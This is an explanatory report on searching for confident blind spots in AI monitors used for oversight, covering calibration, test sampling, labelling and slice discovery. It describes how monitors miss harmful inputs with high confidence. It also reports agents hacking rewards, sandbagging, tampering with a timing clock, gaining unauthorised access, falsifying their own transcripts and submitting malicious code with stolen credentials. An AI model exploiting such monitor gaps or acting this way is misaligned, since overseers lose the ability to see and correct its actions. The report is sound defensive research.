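# Searching for confident blind spots in AI monitors used for oversight

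## What a confident blind spot is and why ordinary testing misses it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and ordinary mail. Most classifiers attach a confidence score to each verdict. A confident blind spot is a kind of input that a person could describe in words and that a classifier repeatedly misclassifies with high confidence.

Much of the research on blind spots began with web filters and image recognition. It now matters for AI oversight because AI companies rely on classifiers to watch their own systems. A monitor is a classifier or model that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs, reasoning or internal activity and flags what looks harmful. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says monitoring is meant to catch mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody sanctioned. It adds that many of the techniques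 are new and that their limits remain poorly understood. A blind spot is one of the worse limits. Any monitor is expected to miss an occasional borderline case, but one with a blind spot passes a whole family of harmful cases and marks each as clearly safe, so nobody has a reason to check them again.

### From score to verdict

Inside most classifiers the verdict starts as a number. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write out the rule for a monitor on Google's Gemini models. The monitor computes a raw score f for a request and adds a constant b. The sigmoid function σ then squeezes the sum into the range between 0 and 1, and the monitor flags the request if the result is above a threshold τ:

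flag if σ(f + b) > τ

With the threshold τ at 0.5, the monitor flags a request that scores 0.93 and passes requests that score 0.04 and 0.47. If we read the score as the probability of harm, the monitor is 96% confident that the request scoring 0.04 is safe, but only 53% confident that the one scoring 0.47 is.

Two rates describe how well the rule works. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor passes, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. If the monitor passes 8 of the harmful requests and flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones, its miss rate is 8% and its false alarm rate is 1%. Even with this low false alarm rate, more than half of the flags are false (99 false, 92 correct) because harmless requests are so much more common.

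Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, which companies are keen to avoid. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of both kinds of error, with the heaviest weight on false alarms over benign material. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) list a low flag rate as one of the main gains of Anthropic's newer system, which flags 0.05% of live traffic, while its predecessor refused 0.38%. Lowering the threshold is also a poor way to catch confident errors. To catch a harmful request that scores 0.04, the operator would have to set the threshold below 0.04, which would also flag a great many harmless requests.

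Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of verdicts that are right. A monitor that gives 1,000 verdicts at 90% confidence is well calibrated at that level if 900 of them are right, and overconfident if only 700 are. A well-calibrated monitor can still have blind spots, because calibration is an average. Suppose a monitor passes 10,000 requests as safe, each with 99% confidence, and 100 of those verdicts are wrong. The monitor is perfectly calibrated at that level, but all 100 errors could fall among 120 requests of a single kind, such as those in one dialect. It would then be right on only 20 of those 120 requests, about 17%, while still reporting 99% confidence.

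### Confident errors

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of classifier error. Older papers call low-confidence errors, such as giving a harmful request a score of 0.47, "known unknowns" because the score itself shows that the classifier is unsure. They call high-confidence errors "unknown unknowns".

Their illustration is a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs using images of only black dogs, white cats and brown cats. The shape of the nose, the whiskers and the eyes are all usable clues, but colour alone separates the two animals perfectly in these images. The classifier may therefore learn to go by colour and ignore the rest, and it would still classify every training image correctly. It would then consistently label white dogs as cats, with high confidence.

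The classifier learned a rule that was right for every example in its training data, but that data left out some kinds of cases that came up in use. Lakkaraju and colleagues attribute such mismatches to biases in how people collected the training data, differences in time or place between training and use, and small shifts in what the task means.

A monitor can go wrong the same way. *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, studies a filter meant to keep advertisements off web pages that contain hate speech. A designer will think of racial hatred, the common case. The paper also mentions hatred of dwarves and of data miners, which are both real, but designers often overlook such cases because they are rare.

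### Why the usual tests miss them

The standard test of a classifier uses held-out data, which are examples its builders set aside before training. These normally come from the same collection as the training examples and have the same gaps. The colour rule would get a perfect score on a held-out set of black dogs and white and brown cats.

Testing on live traffic avoids that problem and runs into another, which is cost. Attenberg and colleagues work through the case of the hate-speech filter. Fewer than 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech. Take 0.1% as the figure, and suppose the filter is right 95% of the time on hateful pages and 95% of the time on harmless ones. A missed page is then a page that is hateful and also among the 5% that the filter gets wrong:

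0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or one page in 20,000

A tester who reads pages at random must therefore read about 20,000 of them, on average, to find one miss, and will see about 1,000 false alarms along the way. Skipping the pages the filter flagged barely helps, because the miss is among the roughly 19,000 that passed. A tester who reads 20,000 pages still has about a 37% chance of finding no miss, and would have to read about 60,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

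A tester can't identify a blind spot from a single miss. If one blind spot accounts for a tenth of the filter's misses, an example of it turns up once in 200,000 pages. A tester who needs ten examples to see the pattern would have to review two million pages, often with more than one reader for each, because single judgements about hate speech are unreliable. Meanwhile, a filter that handles a billion pages lets through 50,000 hateful ones.

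When a credit-card fraud detector misses a fraudulent charge, the customer usually sees the charge and complains, so the company learns of the miss. Attenberg and colleagues point out that when a filter passes a hateful page, usually no one complains and the company never finds out. The same is true of many harmful requests to an AI system, because the person who got the answer doesn't want to report it.

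Testers who know this tend to select only the cases on which the classifier is least certain and send those to a labeller, the person or process that supplies the correct verdict. This is the core of most active learning, the family of methods for choosing which examples are worth labelling. It finds errors at a good rate and is a sensible way to improve a classifier near its borderline, but it passes over confident errors because the classifier is certain about those cases. In the cat-and-dog case, the uncertain images might be grey animals, somewhere between the black dogs and the white cats. The labeller would see many of these, while the white dogs, which the classifier confidently labels "cat", would be among the last images sent.

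A common compromise, which has the same fault to a lesser degree, is to divide the confidence scale into equal bands and draw the same number of cases from each. Since most cases are at the confident end, this over-samples the doubtful ones. The tester finds more errors, but most of them are near misses. Drawing a larger share from the doubtful bands finds more errors overall but fewer confident ones, and a tester who drew only from those bands could find the most errors without finding any confident ones.

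Sampling where the classifier is most confident covers the right region but finds few errors, because a capable classifier is nearly always right there. Attenberg and colleagues estimate that it may take millions of samples to find one confident error, so they paid people to search for such errors instead.

### What a search has to assume

Reading cases at random is too slow, and checking low-confidence cases misses confident errors, so a search needs another way to decide where to look. Most methods rely on two assumptions that Lakkaraju and colleagues state explicitly.

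Confident errors can cluster when they come from gaps in the training data. If the data lacked white dogs, for example, the model may misclassify them, and a tester who finds one such error knows where to look for more. The errors that people found for Attenberg and colleagues did seem to form coherent groups rather than scattered oddities. However, Lakkaraju and colleagues claim that errors cluster only for those that arise from systematic bias in the training data. Finding a confident error with a one-off cause doesn't help the tester find others. Even within a cluster, two inputs can look alike and receive similar confidence while only one of the verdicts is wrong.

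The other assumption is that the available features can describe the cluster. The classifier ignored noses and whiskers, but the images contained them, so a search could still use them to tell white dogs from white cats. If someone had recorded only each animal's colour, white dogs and white cats would have identical records, and no method could do better than blind search.

For AI monitors, the assumption about features looks shakier than the one about clustering. Clustering is plausible, if only because people who find a way past a monitor tend to use it again. But the record a monitor reads may lack the fact that made an action harmful. For example, a log can show that an agent deleted a directory but not whether it had permission. Forbidden and permitted deletions then look the same to the monitor and to anyone searching for its mistakes.

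### The monitors in use in late 2026

Three kinds of monitor do most of the work, and they differ in what they read.

A text guard reads a request or an answer and labels it safe or unsafe. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), classifiers check the inputs and outputs of the company's generally released models in real time and block prohibited cyber activity, such as malware development. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer variant in which the model that held the conversation also judges it. After each of Claude's responses, a short instruction prompts the model to state whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, and how urgently a person should review it. Anthropic has used this method since June 2026. On Claude Fable 5, it flags 78% of the conversations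 that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false alarm rate.

Those percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't fall when both classifiers miss the same kind of harm. However, Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment exposed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. This is fairly direct evidence of gaps in the older monitors, though the errors may not have been confident ones.

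An activation probe is a small classifier that developers train on the monitored model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes between receiving words and producing them. For each word or word-piece in the request, the simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. It then averages these sums over the whole request. This takes almost no extra computation, because the activations already exist. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job. Google DeepMind has put probes that detect cyber misuse into the public versions of Gemini.

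Developers often pair a probe with a slower but better monitor. In the system that Kramár and colleagues tested, requests that score below a lower threshold on the probe pass, and those that score above an upper threshold are flagged. Only requests in between go to a full language model. In one version, these were about 8% of requests, and the combined system had a lower error rate than the probe or the language model alone, though with wide error bars. This design is efficient, but it relies on the probe wherever the probe is confident. A harmful request in the probe's blind spot scores below the lower threshold, so it never reaches the language model that might have caught it. The Anthropic system that Cunningham and colleagues tested on live traffic also puts a probe first and passes on only what the probe flags.

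A transcript monitor is a language model prompted or trained to judge a record of an AI agent's actions, which may include the agent's reasoning. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reports in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that AI companies, outside groups and governments already use AI monitors in training, evaluation and deployment. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) calls AI monitors the main oversight of the agents that developers run for their own work. Anthropic extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of frontier agents in August 2026, after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. It also built a real-time classifier for its test environments that blocks a model's attempts to break out, ends the task and alerts a person.

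GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes a practice in which human reviewers examine the activity a monitor has flagged and decide whether it is concerning. This review filters out false alarms, but it can't catch a confident miss because the monitor never flagged it.

Confidence is also harder to define for transcript monitors, because a prompted language model may return a verdict with no score, as Kramár and colleagues' monitor does. Lakkaraju and colleagues allow for a proxy when there is no confidence score. A tester might use a suspicion rating that the monitor writes out, or the share of repeated runs that agree.

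Anthropic has recently added monitors that translate a model's internal activity into readable text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this, which is to train two copies of a model together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward a faithful description, although the descriptions did become more informative during training. Such tools are attractive because written reasoning may be losing its value as evidence. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The same update, dated 3 December, reports that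 Anthropic now runs monitors based on these tools in production, but that its interpretability team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

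## Deciding which errors to look for and getting correct labels

Before searching any of these monitors, a tester has to decide which errors would count as blind spots. Labels are expensive, so a tester who looks for the wrong errors, or checks them against unreliable labels, can spend the whole budget and learn little about the monitor.

### Which verdict and which threshold

*Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (Maurer and Bennette, 2018) looks only for errors on a "critical class", the category where mistakes have serious consequences. In one of its tests, this class is black cats, which were missing from the training images. For a monitor used for oversight, the critical class is usually harmful material, so the errors to look for are harmful items that the monitor labels "safe". Human review and user complaints tend to reveal false alarms but usually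 not these misses.

False alarms are also worth searching for when a monitor blocks requests automatically. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested text guards on harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito. WildGuard handled 77% of them correctly, and the smallest version of Granite Guardian only 28%. These errors are blind spots too, but it's better to search for them separately from misses, because otherwise a method can look productive by finding many false alarms and no misses.

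The threshold should be the one the operator uses, since it determines which requests pass. Lek and colleagues compare guards at 0.5 because the best threshold depends on how common harmful requests are, which developers often don't know in advance. Someone testing a particular monitor can ask the operator. In a two-stage system like the one Kramár and colleagues tested, the relevant threshold is the probe's lower one, because a request that scores below it passes without a second check.

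To find confident errors, the tester needs a second cutoff well below the operator's threshold, say 0.05, and searches among the requests that score below it. If the operator's threshold is 0.9, a harmful request that scores 0.6 passes, even though that score means the request is more likely harmful than not. This error is worth fixing, but lowering the threshold would fix it.

### What counts as confidence

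Most text guards are language models that answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before producing a word, the model computes a raw score z for every word it could produce. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, convert the raw scores of the two verdict words into a probability:

p(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(safe) + e^z(unsafe))

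With raw scores of 6 for "safe" and 2 for "unsafe", the probability of "unsafe" is about 0.018, so the guard passes the request with 98% confidence.

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that guards' scores shift when someone rephrases the same content, and that smaller guards are less consistent than larger ones. A cautious tester could score several paraphrases of each input and treat a pass as confident only if every paraphrase scores low.

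An activation probe already produces a number, the sum f + b that goes into the sigmoid function. A sum of −4 corresponds to a harm probability of 0.018, and a sum of −8 to 0.0003. The probe learned this scale from its training data, so the probabilities may be very inaccurate on other material. The distance below the threshold is safer to use because it only has to rank the passes from doubtful to certain. To turn the ranking into probabilities, the tester can divide the passes into bands by distance, label a random sample from each band and count the harmful ones. Harm is rare in the most confident band, so the tester needs a great many labels there.

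Transcript monitors are harder to handle. One option is to ask the monitor for a score. METR did this in its *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), which contains 10,919 labelled transcripts of AI agents working on software and research tasks. METR asked each monitor for a score from 0 to 10 and a reason. The best monitors separated good runs from bad ones fairly well. But monitors generally rarely used intermediate scores, so their scores gave little information about their uncertainty, though the best monitor, GPT-5, did better than the others in this respect. In one run, an agent that was supposed to speed up a program tampered with the clock that timed it. A monitor running on an older model, o4-mini, gave this a 0 and wrote that nobody had interfered with the timers.

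Another option is to run the monitor several times and count the votes. If nine of ten runs return "safe", the tester records a confidence of 90%. This estimate is coarse, because even ten "safe" votes out of ten are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a monitor that would vote "safe" only 74% of the time. Votes also measure consistency rather than accuracy. If the transcript lacks the fact that made an action harmful, the monitor can give the same wrong answer on every run.

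Some commercial monitors return only a verdict, without a numerical score. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) has a separate model read the input and the monitor's verdict and estimate whether the verdict is right. The paper tests this on three open guards and 13 datasets, each time keeping the test dataset out of the separate model's training and examples. Granite Guardian's verdicts were right 58% of the time. GPT-5.4, given ten labelled examples, judged 84% of those verdicts correctly and caught 72% of the wrong ones. Qwen3Guard's verdicts were right 68% of the time, and the best version of the method judged 79% of them correctly, but it did better than trusting every verdict on only 6 of the 13 datasets.

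This is a promising way to decide which verdicts to label first, but the test was made easier by how common errors were. The three guards missed between 46% and 59% of harmful inputs on average. Errors would be much harder to find in a monitor that makes one in a thousand verdicts. Another limitation is that GPT-5.4 returned only "correct" or "incorrect". Smaller models that Faulkner and colleagues trained for the job gave probabilities but were less accurate.

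### Why a count of confident errors proves little

Early searches counted any error above a fixed confidence as a find, with the cutoff typically at 0.65 for two-way classifiers. Maurer and Bennette object that some of these errors are to be expected. If 100 verdicts each carry 70% confidence, about 30 of them should be wrong, and a tester who finds those 30 has only confirmed that the confidence figures are accurate. A higher cutoff makes expected errors rarer but doesn't eliminate them. A monitor that passes a million requests a day at 99.9% confidence should still pass about 1,000 of them wrongly.

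A badly chosen measure of success can favour the wrong search method. Maurer and Bennette examined an earlier scoring rule that gave credit for errors near confidently classified cases. On four datasets, sending the labeller the least certain cases scored higher under that rule than the search designed to maximise that score.

Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, use a measure that allows for the expected errors, the standardized discovery ratio (SDR):

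SDR = errors found / sum of (1 − confidence) over all the cases queried

The ratio is the number of errors found divided by the number expected from the monitor's confidence. Suppose a tester labels 50 verdicts that the monitor gave with 90% confidence each. The expected number of errors is 50 × 0.1 = 5, so if the tester finds 12, the ratio is 12 / 5 = 2.4. When the search covers only "safe" verdicts, 1 − confidence is the harm score, so the expected number of misses is the sum of the harm scores.

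A ratio of 1 means that errors turned up at the predicted rate. The meaning of a higher ratio depends on how the tester chose the cases. With random sampling, the expected ratio can exceed 1 only if the monitor is overconfident at some level, meaning that it is right less often than its confidence implies. In a small sample, though, the observed ratio can exceed 1 by chance. If the 90% figure were accurate, a random sample of 50 would contain 7 or more errors, a ratio of at least 1.4, about 23% of the time, and 12 or more about 0.3% of the time.

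Most searches don't sample at random, because they target requests where errors are likely. Bennette and colleagues note that the proof then fails, so a high ratio still suggests overconfidence but no longer establishes it. In the earlier example, the monitor gave 10,000 verdicts at 99% confidence, and all 100 errors fell on 120 requests in one dialect. A tester who labelled only those 120 would find 100 errors where the scores predict 1.2, a ratio of 83, although the monitor is perfectly calibrated at that confidence level overall. The ratio is strong evidence that the monitor is overconfident on that dialect, but it gives no information about the other 9,880 requests. Even for the dialect, the evidence would be weaker if the tester had chosen that group only after seeing where the errors fell.

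A high ratio can also arise without a blind spot. If a guard reports 99% confidence but is right only 90% of the time on every kind of input, a random sample will give a ratio of about 10. To prevent this, Bennette and colleagues recalibrated their classifiers before the search using temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a single constant fitted on labelled data. A tester who can't adjust the monitor can instead measure the ratio on a random sample and use it as a baseline. If the baseline is 10, a search that gives a ratio of 12 has found very little.

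The ratio of observed to expected errors becomes unstable at extreme confidence. For a hundred verdicts at 99.99% confidence, the expected number of errors is 0.01, so a single miss or a single wrong label gives a ratio of 100. If a monitor gives a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 to everything it passes, and the tester reads 0 as certainty, the expected number of errors is zero and the ratio is undefined. It makes sense to report the raw counts alongside the ratio.

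### How well calibrated text guards are

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. The tester sorts verdicts into bands by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each band. Suppose a guard gives 900 verdicts at 98% confidence, of which 90% are right, and 100 verdicts at 70% confidence, of which 60% are right. Its expected calibration error is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.2 percentage points.

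In October 2024, Liu and colleagues measured the calibration error, or the gap between confidence and accuracy, of nine guard models on twelve benchmarks. They regard an error above 10% as poor, and every guard's average exceeded that. The lowest average was 14.4% on users' requests (WildGuard) and 11.4% on models' answers (MD-Judge). Most of the guards they examined in detail gave the majority of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence, more than their accuracy justified.

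Calibration error varied widely around the averages. The original Llama Guard had an error of 9% on one set of requests and 68% on another, and its error on answers written by different chatbots ranged from 10.5% to 49.4%. WildGuard was very good at classifying requests disguised to get past safeguards, scoring 92.8 out of 100 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, yet its calibration error on them was 34.9%. Liu and colleagues found that temperature scaling helped with answers. For requests, correcting the guard's built-in bias towards one verdict word worked better, and this needs no labelled examples.

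These guards are old, but newer ones still have the problem. Lek and colleagues found an average error of 13.8% for Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest guards in their comparison, and 8.75% for their own, LLaDA-Guard. They attribute the problem to training most guards only to predict one verdict word, which a guard can do by relying on a few telltale phrases. When they revealed prompts to such guards a tenth at a time, the harm score often jumped from low to nearly certain as soon as a suspicious phrase appeared. LLaDA-Guard instead compares how well the whole text fits the labels "safe" and "unsafe", and its scores moved more gradually. *Guarding the Meaning* reports that training a guard to score paraphrases alike also improved its calibration.

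Lek and colleagues also report an "overconfident error rate", the share of all test cases that a guard gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. This is closer to what someone looking for blind spots needs. By this measure too, Qwen3Guard did clearly worse than LLaDA-Guard, although it was the best guard at ranking harmful cases above harmless ones. Good classification is therefore not evidence that a guard's confidence can be trusted.

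*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) describes a deeper flaw in ordinary calibration error. Biswas tested three detectors of prompt injection, which is the planting of instructions in text that an AI system will read. Biswas set each detector's threshold to give 1% false alarms on a clean benchmark and, as many operators would, kept it fixed while the inputs changed. The miss rate ranged from 1% to 97% depending on the inputs. Wherever there were at least ten misses, the average confidence of the wrong "safe" verdicts was between 0.99 and 1.00.

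On one of these sets, a detector had a calibration error of 0.06, which would pass most audits, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.91. The set contained 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, and each case counts equally. Even if the detector gave every attack a score of zero, the attacks could add at most 60 / 838, or about 0.07, to the overall error. In general, m confident misses among N cases add at most m / N. Harmful requests are far rarer in live traffic than in this test set, so a monitor could miss every one of them with complete confidence and still have a very low calibration error.

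The figure of 0.99 shows that the score is no help in spotting a miss, but it doesn't show that the misses share a describable property, which would make them a blind spot. A detector that gives nearly every input a score close to 0 or 1 will be confident about its misses, whichever inputs it misses.

Faulkner and colleagues found that changed conditions affect outside models too. On a new dataset, these models' probability estimates became unreliable but could still rank verdicts usefully. With the best rankings, the researchers could keep between 37.5% and 52% of a guard's verdicts at an error rate of 15% among those kept. Testers therefore have reason to trust the order of the scores more than their values, and to measure calibration again on the kind of material the monitor will process.

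### Where correct labels come from

All of these measures assume that the labeller is right, and this assumption matters most when the monitor is confident. Suppose a well-calibrated monitor gives 1,000 verdicts at 99% confidence, so that 10 are wrong, and the labeller errs 6% of the time. The tester will see about 69 disagreements, of which about 59 are the labeller's mistakes, and will compute a ratio of 6.9. To test a monitor at 99% confidence, the tester needs labels that are well over 99% accurate, or a second check of every apparent error.

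**Human review** is the obvious source of correct labels, but MALT shows that it takes a lot of work. METR wanted examples of reward hacking, where an agent gets a good score in a way the task forbids, and of sandbagging, where it underperforms on purpose. METR searched existing runs for odd scores and for words such as "cheating" and "hack", with some help from a model, and people reviewed every reward-hacking run before including it. METR also instructed models to misbehave, and had another model remove any mention of those instructions from the recorded reasoning. Contractors and METR staff reviewed 2,690 runs in all, of which 1,014 were benign. The remaining 8,229 runs are presumed benign because METR neither found nor prompted misbehaviour in them. METR estimates that 6% of these labels are wrong.

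Six per cent of 8,229 is about 490 runs, far more than the 184 or fewer unprompted examples of notable behaviour in the whole collection. A monitor that flagged none of the 490 would be scored as correct on all of them, so the unreviewed runs are nearly useless for finding misses. METR reports its own monitor results on the reviewed runs only.

Even careful reviewers can judge only the transcripts they are given. A keyword search favours agents that describe what they are doing, so misbehaviour that agents don't mention is probably scarce in MALT. METR also thinks that some sandbagging leaves no sign in a transcript. Other search methods helped METR find a few obvious cases of reward hacking that its monitors had failed to flag, and labels drawn from the monitors' flags would have missed these. Human review may not be possible for monitors on live products because, as Faulkner and colleagues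 point out, privacy rules and contracts can stop people from reading users' requests.

**Paired examples** avoid most of the reading needed to get correct labels. Biswas took ordinary emails and tables and inserted an instruction into copies of some of them. The labels are known from the start, and because each copy differs from its original only by the inserted instruction, that instruction is the likely cause of any change in the score. However, the label shows only that an instruction was inserted, not that it was harmful. Some of the available instructions merely asked for a book recommendation or a summary. Biswas dropped these because a detector would arguably be right to pass them. Keeping them would have meant counting sensible verdicts as confident errors.

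**Observed outcomes** settle that question more directly. Biswas gave the altered documents to two open language models to see whether they followed the inserted instructions. A program checked the result where the effect left a clear trace, and another language model judged the rest. Biswas also ran the models on the unaltered documents and subtracted the rate at which they showed the same behavior. A tester can log which files an agent opens, or recompute the result it reports and compare the two.

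Labels based on outcomes depend on the model that receives the input, so an instruction that fails on a small model might work on another. They also leave out failed attempts. METR labels a MALT run as misbehaviour if the agent tried, whether or not it succeeded, partly because success is often hard to define, though it acknowledges that attempts can be ambiguous too. Testers of text guards similarly have to decide whether a request the guard lets through counts as a miss only if the model then answers it. The rule has to match the monitor's purpose. For example, an operator who wants to hear about attempted sabotage needs labels that record attempts.

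**AI reviewers** are the only practical source of labels when the records are very long. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. In twelve passes over the whole collection, the model looked for one behaviour at a time, such as deceiving humans or tampering with transcripts. It listed the most relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5.

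The investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, although it paid for the whole analysis, not just the labels. Human readers could not have covered the material in the time available at any price.

The quality was mixed. A sweep for deception missed that agents had learned to falsify parts of their own transcripts. The researchers discovered this in follow-up work and added a sweep for it, which found 96 transcripts with falsified entries but missed several cases they already knew about. One reviewing agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The wording of the question also affected the results. At least 20% of agents showed an interest in tampering with their transcripts under a narrow reading of the criteria, and around 50%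 did under looser versions that also included some other forms of cheating.

METR expects that other errors remain uncaught. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and so tended to describe bad behaviour charitably. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A labeller with this bias makes mistakes in the same direction as a monitor that wrongly passes bad behaviour, and when both make the same mistake, the miss doesn't show up in the results.

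METR also could not rule out that the reviewer misled it on purpose. About 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers noticed no specific lies but doubt they would have caught them. I would put more weight on the ordinary errors, for which there is direct evidence, but both problems are reasons to avoid labelling with the model that does the monitoring.

Written criteria make labels more consistent, provided they suit the purpose. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the researchers gave Claude Fable a plain description of each behaviour, some annotated transcripts and examples of finished criteria for other behaviours. The model drafted detailed criteria, which the researchers reviewed and rewrote by hand. They particularly wanted to avoid false accusations in severe cases. That is reasonable for measuring how often agents misbehave, but strict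 criteria are wrong for finding harm that a monitor missed, because borderline harm gets labelled harmless and the monitor's decision to pass it is counted as correct.

People can check a random sample of the cases that both the monitor and the labeller called harmless, whoever does the labelling. If they reread 300 and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% sure that fewer than 1% of those labels are wrong. That is enough to test verdicts the monitor gives with 90% confidence. For verdicts at 99.9%, they would need to reread about 3,000 cases without finding a mistake just to show that fewer than 0.1% of the labels are wrong.

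## Grouping labelled errors to find slices

A tester can read through labelled errors and look for a pattern. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues tried this with an image classifier that detects cars. It had made 155 errors on 50,000 photographs, and patterns were slow and difficult to spot by eye. They then ran their program, Domino, on the same photographs. One group it returned held 15 pictures, mostly of cars seen from the inside, which the classifier tended to miss.

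A slice is a subset of the data whose members share a describable property. A slice discovery method is an algorithm that searches labelled data for slices on which a classifier does badly. It takes the inputs, the correct labels and the classifier's verdicts, and returns groups of inputs. In *Domino* (2022), the same researchers count a slice as a weak spot if

accuracy inside the slice < accuracy outside it − ε

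where the margin ε depends on the application. The members of the slice must also share a concept that an expert in the field would recognise. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. The set of all errors has an accuracy of zero, but its members may have nothing in common. "Messages in Spanish" is a clear description, but the classifier may handle those messages perfectly well.

A tester looking for misses should compare harmful inputs only with other harmful inputs. Otherwise, a group can look weak just because it contains more harmful requests, which give the monitor more chances to miss one. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) includes this restriction in its definition, which compares the error rates of inputs with and without an attribute when both have the same correct label. To search for confident errors, the tester can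 count only the misses that score below the second, stricter cutoff.

### An example by hand

Suppose a filter flags scam messages that score above 0.5. A tester collects eight messages, all of them scams.

| No. | Message | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Your parcel is held. Pay the fee. | 0.91 | flagged |
| 2 | Hi love, my parcel is stuck. Can you cover the fee? | 0.03 | missed |
| 3 | Customs has your parcel. Settle the duty today. | 0.04 | missed |
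| 4 | Hey, my parcel needs a deposit. Could you lend it to me? | 0.02 | missed |
| 5 | Your bank account is locked. Verify now. | 0.96 | flagged |
| 6 | Hi Mum, my bank card broke. Can you send the rent? | 0.04 | missed |
| 7 | Your tax refund is waiting. Claim it today. | 0.97 | flagged |
| 8 | Final notice: your tax is overdue. | 0.94 | flagged |

To group these automatically, a program needs an embedding, which is a list of numbers for each message, set so that similar messages lie close together. If the embedding mostly reflects subject matter, the messages fall into three groups: parcels (1 to 4), banking (5 and 6) and tax (7 and 8). The filter missed three of the four parcel messages, one of the two banking messages and none of the tax messages, so the tester would name the slice "scams about parcels".

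An embedding that mostly reflects tone gives two groups instead. Messages 2, 4 and 6 read as if a friend or relative wrote them, and the filter missed all three. The other five sound official, and the filter missed only one of them. The slice is now "scams that pose as someone the reader knows".

The two names imply different repairs. If the developer adds parcel scams to the training data but tone was the real problem, the filter will keep missing messages like number 6. Eight messages are too few to tell which name is right. If the four misses had fallen at random, a given group of three would contain only misses about 7% of the time, and a given group of four would contain at least three misses about 24% of the time. The tester also looked at five groups, which makes a chance pattern more likely. New messages, such as official notices about parcels and personal pleas about tax, would help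 separate the two explanations.

### Searching recorded attributes

The oldest approach uses facts already recorded about each input instead of embeddings. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes Slice Finder, a program that defines a slice by a short list of conditions, such as "country is Germany and gender is male". The paper gives the example of a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The model's average loss of 0.35 looked acceptable, but its loss was 0.22 for women, 0.41 for men and 0.56 for the roughly 400 people with doctorates.

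The loss here is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct answer. It suits a search for confident errors because it penalises them heavily. A harmful request that a monitor scores at 0.02 has a loss of 3.9, compared with 0.8 for one it scores at 0.45.

Slice Finder keeps a slice only if it passes two tests. One checks that the higher loss is statistically significant. The other checks that the difference is large enough to matter, using the effect size

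φ = √2 × (average loss inside − average loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside)

If the average losses are 1.2 and 0.4 and both variances are 1, the effect size is 0.8, which is large by the usual convention. The program starts with single conditions and adds more only as needed. It ranks the slices that pass by fewest conditions, then by largest size.

The number of candidate slices grows quickly as conditions are combined. Twenty yes-or-no attributes give 40 slices with one condition, 760 with two and 9,120 with three. At the usual 5% significance level, testing all 9,920 could report up to about 500 weak spots, on average, in a classifier that had none. Slice Finder guards against this with a testing budget, which shrinks with each test and grows with each discovery.

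Later programs tried to make the search faster. According to *AutoSlicer* (2022), SliceLine turns the search into matrix arithmetic, which computers do efficiently. *AutoSlicer* also explains that a monitor may do badly on long messages in Spanish even if it does well on long messages and on messages in Spanish, so a program can't discard those two larger slices just because the monitor does well on each. Size is a safer reason to discard a slice, because adding a condition can never make it bigger. *HiBug2* (2025) adds attributes one at a time, looks for matches only within the parent slice and drops any slice with too few examples.

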